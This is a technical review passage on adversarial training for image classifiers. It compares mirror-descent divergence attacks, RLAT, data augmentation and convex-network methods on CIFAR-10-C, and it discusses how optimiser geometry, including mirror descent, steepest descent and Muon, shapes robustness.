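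Chance may also explain the smaller differences. Leghettas and Püschel trained each model once because they lacked the computing power for repeated runs. However, they published two sets of results for the same kind of PGD model, which differ by 0.73 points on contrast and 0.2 to 0.3 on fog and zoom blur. In *ODF-Net* (2026), which proposes a modified network and repeats every run three times, the standard deviation on defocus blur ranges from 0.12 to 1.10 points. The contrast gain is far larger than this, but the zoom-blur model's 0.73-point gain on zoom blur falls within that range.

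### Corruptions that the table omits

The standard CIFAR-10-C average covers 15 corruptions, and Leghettas and Püschel give results for four. They trained usable divergences for six others (elastic distortion, spatter, JPEG compression, snow, motion blur and saturation), but adversarial training with these did not improve on earlier methods.

They also left out the noise corruptions. The divergence is designed to put noisy images far from the clean image, so training on the Bregman ball does not teach the classifier to resist noise. The omission affects the average because ordinary training does worst on noise, and RLAT improves on it most there. If the zoom-blur model matched ordinary training on the other 11 corruptions, its gains on these four would raise the 15-corruption average by about 1 point. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments, RLAT raises it by 9.5 points, from 74.6% to 84.1%.

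### Training on the test corruptions

CIFAR-10-C is meant to measure a model's robustness to corruptions that were not used in training. Kireev and colleagues therefore avoid training methods that overlap with the test corruptions, and they report results for models trained on Gaussian noise separately. The contrast divergence is a problem by this standard because it was trained with the same contrast reduction as the test, at the same five severities. The classifier is never trained on those images directly, but the divergence can pass on information about them.

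The cross-corruption results partly answer this objection. The zoom-blur, brightness and fog divergences were trained without contrast-reduced images, yet all three models beat ordinary training on contrast by at least 5 points. Picking the best of the four models after seeing the test scores inflates the reported accuracy, but even the lowest score, 83.77%, is well above the 78.13% from ordinary training.

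A defender who can generate the corruption could train on the corrupted images directly, so it is unclear why they would need a divergence. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments, adding Gaussian noise to half of the training images raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 47.1% to 90.8%, compared with 86.0% for RLAT. Leghettas and Püschel do not compare their contrast model with one trained on contrast-reduced images.

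In response, they trained a divergence without CIFAR-10-C corruptions. They used the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity data (BAPPS), the human similarity judgements introduced earlier, with a BAPPS distortion in place of the corrupted image. They then trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on the resulting Bregman balls. Their results table has no row for ordinary training, so the first row here repeats the figures from the previous table.

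| Training | Contrast | Fog | Zoom blur | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.13 | 88.72 | 78.86 | 95.12 |
| ℓ2 PGD | 63.19 | 77.18 | 86.08 | 93.65 |
| RLAT | 62.87 | 77.01 | 85.89 | 93.28 |
| BAPPS divergence | 77.70 | 88.00 | 87.12 | 93.61 |

The BAPPS model beats PGD and RLAT on all three corruptions, and by 11 to 15 points on contrast and fog. On contrast and fog, however, it scores 0.43 and 0.72 points below ordinary training, which is within the variation between runs. It clearly improves on ordinary training only on zoom blur, by 8.26 points. The corruption-specific models' large gain on contrast disappears with independent data.

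The BAPPS model gains as much on zoom blur as ℓ2 training does, with almost none of the loss on contrast and fog. AdvProp, an older method that trains on ℓ∞ attacks but normalises clean and attacked images separately, comes close. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, it gained 6.1 points on zoom blur and lost only 0.3 on fog, but it lost 7.8 on contrast. The BAPPS model improved on earlier methods only for the three corruptions in the table.

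### Missing tests

Leghettas and Püschel did not attack the finished models inside the Bregman balls they had trained on, with either the one-step attack or a stronger one, so none of these figures measures robustness there. A model can learn to resist a one-step attack but remain defenceless against an attack with several steps, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Kireev and colleagues checked their RLAT models for it with Laidlaw and colleagues' multi-step perceptual attack, and found them more robust than models trained with ℓ2 attacks. The equivalent check here would be a multi-step mirror-descent attack with exact projection and larger steps.

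The paper also reports no ℓp attacks on the trained models. The mirror-descent models may well be weak against them, because the balls used in training exclude noise-like changes of any useful size. The zoom-blur model's high clean accuracy, 95.16% compared with 95.12% for ordinary training, is consistent with this, since training that confers ℓp robustness usually lowers clean accuracy.

They also did not train classifiers on large images. They show a few 256 × 256 photographs on which the CIFAR-10 divergence still separates corruption from noise, and they expect the method to scale with more hardware. That may be optimistic, since RLAT raised average accuracy under corruption only from 47.5% to 48.8% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class set of full-sized photographs.

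### Later work with convex networks

The closest later work, *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026), also trains a convex network ψ, but uses its gradient to turn a clean image x directly into the attacked image ∇ψ(x). The adversary may move images any distance but incurs a penalty proportional to the squared ℓ2 distance. The geometry is therefore still Euclidean, with no mirror map or learned ball.

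They use a convex network because attacking each image separately can move the images farther than necessary. Suppose an attack moves image a to A and image b to B, but moving a to B and b to A would take less total squared distance. The swap would produce the same set of attacked images at a lower penalty, so the original attack can't have been optimal. The gradient of a convex function never produces such a pairing. A second method, multi-start particle ascent, gets the same benefit without a network by letting each image in a batch adopt another image's attacked version whenever that scores better.

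Unlike the 2024 paper, their paper reports results for ℓ2 attacks as well as corruptions. The table gives the accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ2 radius 0.5 and the average accuracy over the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, both in percent.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10-C | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.12 | 0.20 | 81.92 | not given |
| ℓ2 PGD | 90.05 | 50.26 | 79.89 | 659 s |
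| Multi-start ascent | 91.39 | 54.47 | 83.23 | 3,612 s |
| Convex network | 91.41 | 57.71 | 82.77 | 4,037 s |

Both new methods are clearly better than PGD training under attack, but they take about six times as long. On corruptions, they gain only 1.31 and 0.85 points over ordinary training. These gains are concentrated at the highest severity, where ordinary training scores 68.41% and the two methods score 74.51% and 73.95%. The absolute figures aren't comparable with those of Kireev and colleagues, whose ordinary model averaged 74.6%.

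### Data augmentation does better on corruptions

The strongest results on CIFAR-10-C come from data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images without any attack. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes it as a dominant approach to corruption robustness. One widely used method, AugMix, blends several randomly transformed copies of an image, and an optional loss term rewards consistent predictions across the copies. Kireev and colleagues tested AugMix on the same kind of network that Leghettas and Püschel used.

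| Training | Average over 15 corruptions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 83.4 |
| RLAT | 84.1 |
| AugMix with consistency term | 88.6 |
| AugMix with consistency term and RLAT | 89.6 |

More recent augmentation methods score higher. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) report 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C, which they describe as the state of the art. They mixed the training set with images from a pool of one million generated by a diffusion model, repainted some of the images in the style of randomly chosen paintings, and then applied TrivialAugment, which makes random geometric and photometric changes. Their average over many corruptions exceeds the best mirror-descent score on contrast alone. Part of the difference may come from the extra images and the choice of network, since their main model is a wide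 residual network.

The objection to training on the test corruptions also applies to some augmentation methods, because random photometric changes can resemble the contrast and brightness corruptions. Kireev and colleagues removed overlapping transformations before their comparison, and AugMix still beat RLAT by 4.5 points. Changing the network can also help, without attacks or augmentation. The modified ResNet-18 in *ODF-Net*, trained only on clean images, raised accuracy on defocus blur from 75.33% to 79.30%.

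Adversarial training may still be useful when combined with augmentation. RLAT added 1.0 point to AugMix with the consistency term, 1.9 points to AugMix without it, and 2.5 points to DeepAugment, another augmentation method. Leghettas and Püschel did not combine their attack with augmentation. The BAPPS divergence would be the natural one to test, because RLAT's main weakness is the accuracy it loses on contrast and fog, where the BAPPS model loses almost none.

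## When the attack and the training algorithm use different geometries

In adversarial training, the attack searches over images and the training algorithm searches over the model's weights. Mirror descent can perform either search, and the two searches can use different base functions. The base function for the weights matters because many sets of weights can fit the same training data, and the optimiser's geometry influences which of them training finds. For linear classifiers, one can calculate the effects of both geometries.

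### What an attack subtracts from the margin

A linear classifier with weights w gives the image x the label +1 if ⟨w, x⟩ is positive and −1 if it is negative. If the true label is y, the margin y⟨w, x⟩ is positive exactly when the classifier is right. A change δ to the image changes the margin by y⟨w, δ⟩. If the attacker must keep ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, the largest possible reduction is ε times the dual norm of the weights, so the worst-case margin is

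y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Apart from pixel limits, this is exact for every ε, because the score is linear in the image.

Suppose a two-pixel image has values x = (0.12, 0.08), measured from mid-grey, with label y = +1 and ε = 0.11. A linear classifier with weights (3, 2) has a margin of 0.52 on this image. An ℓ2 attack reduces the margin by 0.11 × 3.61 = 0.40, so the classifier is still right, but an ℓ∞ attack reduces it by 0.11 × 5 = 0.55, which makes the classifier wrong. With weights (1, 0), the margin is only 0.12, but either attack reduces it by 0.11, so the classifier is still right under both.

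Doubling the weights doubles the margin without changing any prediction, so we divide the margin by ‖w‖_q to compare margins fairly. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) shows that this normalized margin is the ℓp distance from the image to the classifier's decision boundary.

An attack within a small Bregman ball subtracts an amount that depends on both the image and the weights. This is the earlier estimate for a linearised loss, with w in place of the gradient. For the generalised KL divergence, it is about √(2ε Σ xᵢwᵢ²). With w = (3, 2) and ε = 0.002, the attack subtracts about 0.171 at the image (0.81, 0.01) but only 0.115 at (0.01, 0.81), because the pixel with the larger weight is dark in the second image.

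On the probability simplex, the same substitution shows that an attack within a small KL ball of radius ε lowers the score by about √(2ε) times the standard deviation of the weights under x. Suppose a classifier scores texts by the shares of three words, with weights (1, 0, −1). Texts with shares (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and (0.35, 0.60, 0.05) both score 0.30. The standard deviations are 0.78 and 0.56, so an attack with ε = 0.1 lowers the scores to about −0.05 and 0.05 (the exact scores are −0.06 and 0.05). Only the first text changes label. A norm-ball attack would have lowered both scores by the same amount. No single norm of the weights therefore measures robustness to the KL attack, and the theorems in the rest of this section assume norm balls.

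### Which classifier the optimiser selects

If some linear classifier gets every training example right, infinitely many do. Logistic and exponential losses have no minimum among these classifiers, because scaling up the weights always lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit during training, and only their direction affects the predicted classes. Researchers call an optimiser's tendency to approach a particular direction its implicit bias.

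Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin, or equivalently the smallest ℓ2 norm among weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Sun, Ahn and colleagues (2022), in *Mirror Descent Maximizes Generalized Margin and Can Be Implemented Efficiently*, extended this to mirror descent with h(w) = ‖w‖_q^q/q for q > 1, which selects the weights with the smallest ℓq norm under the same margin constraint. Sun and colleagues later proved the same for any homogeneous base function, where scaling w multiplies h(w) by a fixed power of the scale. Mirror descent then approaches the direction of the weights with the largest margin among those with h(w) ≤ 1.

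The proof adapts an argument from regression, where some weights fit the data exactly and each mirror step reduces the divergence from them to the current weights. In classification no finite weights reach zero loss, so the proof replaces those fixed weights with a moving target that points in the limiting direction and grows at the same rate as the current weights.

The type of loss matters too. With the hinge loss, which is exactly zero once the margin reaches 1, even gradient descent does not consistently favor one kind of solution. In an example from Sun and colleagues, two runs from the same starting point end at the weights (1, 2, 1) with a step size of 2 and at (2, 1, 3) with a step size of 3.

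The table shows which weights have the smallest norm when the two-pixel image is the only training example, and how far the image lies from the decision boundary with those weights.

| Smallest norm | Direction of weights | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (1, 0) | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| ℓ2 | (3, 2) | 0.173 | 0.144 | 0.104 |
| ℓ∞ | (1, 1) | 0.200 | 0.141 | 0.100 |

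Gradient descent finds the weights (3, 2), which are best against ℓ2 attacks, but an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.11 defeats them. The best weights against ℓ∞ attacks have the smallest ℓ1 norm. Mirror descent can't use q = 1, because h would not be strictly convex, but it can use a nearby value. With q = 1.1, the weights approach the ratio 58:1, and the ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is 0.119.

### Gradient descent with adversarial training

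In this example the optimiser never saw an attack. With adversarial training and the exponential loss, the objective for a linear classifier becomes

Σ exp(−yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ + ε‖w‖_q),

where the sum runs over the training examples. Gradient descent on this objective still favours a small ℓ2 norm. It approaches the weights that maximise the smallest worst-case margin divided by ‖w‖₂, so the attack's norm appears in the numerator and the optimiser's in the denominator. *Faster Margin Maximization Rates* calls this the mixed-norm margin.

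*Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) proves how quickly gradient descent approaches the largest possible mixed-norm margin. For ℓs attacks with 1 < s ≤ 2, the shortfall after T steps is of order (log N)/T, where N is the number of training examples. The previous rate for attacks other than ℓ2 was of order 1/log T. Starting from 1,000 steps, reducing the bound tenfold takes 10,000 steps at the new rate and 10³⁰ at the old one.

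The faster rate requires step sizes inversely proportional to the current loss, because otherwise the steps shrink with the gradient. For the exponential loss, the gradient divided by the loss is the negative of a weighted average of the terms yᵢ(xᵢ + δᵢ), with weights proportional to exp(−margin). These are Hedge weights on the training examples, and Wang and colleagues derive their rates from regret bounds for a game between the classifier, the example weights and the perturbations.

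The theorem also requires ε to be less than half the ℓs distance from the nearest training example to the boundary of the ordinary ℓ2 max-margin classifier. With momentum, the rate improves to log N/T² for s ≤ 2 and is log N/T for finite s above 2. Neither range includes the ℓ∞ attack, the usual one on images. Wang and colleagues analyse mirror descent only for training without attacks. Their basic rate there is of order log N · log T/((q − 1)T), which gets worse as q approaches 1, the value that suits ℓ∞ attacks.

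### The cost of a mismatch

Tsilivis and colleagues study steepest descent instead of mirror descent. They prove that, in the limit of tiny steps, adversarial training with steepest descent in the ℓr norm approaches the weights with the smallest ℓr norm among those that classify every perturbed training example correctly. The result covers ℓ∞ attacks but gives no convergence rate. An equivalent problem is to minimise ‖w‖ᵣ + λ‖w‖_q subject to classifying the clean examples correctly. Here λ grows with ε, so the attack's geometry has more influence when the attack is stronger.

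In the two-pixel example, gradient descent without attacks approaches the direction (3, 2). With ℓ∞ attacks of size ε = 0.05, it approaches (7, 3), which raises the ℓ∞ distance from 0.104 to 0.108. From ε = 0.08 upwards, it approaches (1, 0), the best possible direction. In general, once ε equals the largest distance that any linear classifier can achieve on the training set, the same solutions are available to all the optimisers.

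Below that limit, different optimisers can all resist every attack on the training images and still differ on new ones. Tsilivis and colleagues bound the error on new images under ℓ∞ attacks. If weights w* label all images robustly, the attack adds a term to the bound that is proportional to ε‖w*‖₁ when training favours small ℓ1 norms, and to ε√n‖w*‖₂ when it favours small ℓ2 norms. With n = 512 and four non-zero weights of size 1, these quantities are 4ε and about 45ε. If all 512 weights have size 1, both are 512ε. The parts of the bounds that don't involve the attack can then favour ℓ2, particularly when the images have few non-zero entries, so matching the optimiser to the attack isn't always best.

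Simulations with 512-dimensional data compared gradient descent with coordinate descent, which is steepest descent in the ℓ1 norm. When neither the images nor the true weights were sparse, the two methods generalised about equally well without attacks. Under ℓ∞ adversarial training with few examples, robust accuracy fell from training data to new data by over 20 percentage points more for gradient descent than for coordinate descent. The bounds had predicted little difference in this case, so they don't fully explain the result. Coordinate descent was sometimes worse on clean images even where it was more robust.

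A third method replaced each weight with u² − v² and ran gradient descent on u and v. It generalised far better than gradient descent on w, although both can represent the same classifiers. When the steps are small, the method is equivalent to mirror descent on w with the hyperbolic entropy, so the simulation is close to a direct test of mirror descent on weights. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the method tends to a stationary point of a problem whose minimum has the smallest ℓ1 norm, but not that it reaches the minimum.

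### What carries over to deep networks

Some of the theory extends to homogeneous networks, in which scaling all the weights multiplies the output by a fixed power of the scale. ReLU networks without bias terms or skip connections are homogeneous. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich et al., 2024) proves that once such a network fits its training data, steepest descent with tiny steps increases a smoothed margin measured in the optimiser's norm. Any limiting direction of the weights is a stationary point of the corresponding margin problem, but not necessarily the best solution. This margin compares the output with the size of the weights, so a large margin does not guarantee that images are far from the decision boundary.

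That theorem does not cover adversarial training. Lyu and Zhu proved a similar result for gradient descent with adversarial training in 2022, provided that scaling the weights leaves the worst perturbations unchanged. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the margin theory to newer optimisers and lists the consequences for adversarial robustness as an open question.

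Experiments suggest that the linear rule for matching geometries does not transfer to neural networks. In a linear model, sign descent, which is steepest descent in the ℓ∞ norm, favours weights with a small ℓ∞ norm, and these are the least robust to ℓ∞ attacks in the two-pixel table. But when Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten 2s from 7s under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.2, sign descent beat gradient descent by an average of 4.11 points of robust accuracy over three runs, although both reached 100% on the training images. With convolutional networks, gradient descent was more robust.

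Sun and colleagues trained deep networks with mirror descent and found that the choice of base function significantly changed how well the networks generalised. But their theorems cover only linear models.

### Muon and adversarial training

Muon, an optimiser now common in training language models, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It takes the momentum-averaged gradient and sets all its non-zero singular values to 1, much as a sign step gives all entries the same size. Without momentum, this is steepest descent in the spectral norm (the largest singular value). In a linear model, a small spectral norm protects against perturbations bounded in the dual norm, which is the sum of the singular values. This bound is not one of the usual ℓp constraints.

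Practical versions may not keep this bias. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) studies linear classifiers trained with the approximation that Muon uses in practice. This approximation divides the gradient G by its norm plus a small constant, 10⁻⁷ by default, then applies a fixed number of polynomial steps. Late in training, G is much smaller than the constant, so the update is nearly proportional to G and Muon selects the same classifier as gradient descent. Deep networks probably stop training long before their gradients get that small, so the result may have little bearing on them.

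*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares Muon with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and AdamW, a variant of Adam. The table gives percentage accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks at the best checkpoint. The first five networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, and the last on ImageNet with a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks.

| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
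|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 45.81 | 39.64 | 43.86 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 44.11 | 42.47 | 46.71 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 41.12 | 42.59 | 46.58 |
| ViT-B | 30.97 | 12.12 | 30.36 |
| ViT-L | 34.26 | 12.85 | 31.79 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 22.22 | 7.62 | 19.04 |

Muon beats SGD only on the two wide networks. SGD's accuracy falls from the first row to the third as the networks get larger, which suggests that its settings were poorly suited to the wide networks. Yan and colleagues give one initial learning rate, 1.0, for all the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

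Muon's lead over SGD also doesn't depend much on the attack's geometry. In separate WideResNet-34-10 training runs against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, Muon led at the final checkpoint by 6.6, 6.3 and 7.1 points against the attack used in training. If the lead came from matching the attack's geometry, it should be larger for one norm than for the others, so more stable training seems a likelier explanation.

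Yan and colleagues' theory supports only a weak link between Muon and robustness. With weight decay of 0.0005, Muon keeps each layer's spectral norm below about 2,000, provided the norm starts below that. The guarantee multiplies these limits over all the layers, so it is far too loose to certify any image. Yan and colleagues present it as a constraint on training rather than a tight certificate. They attribute the ImageNet result to Muon's sensitivity to the learning rate and other settings at that scale, and say Muon needs more tuning before anyone can draw firm conclusions.
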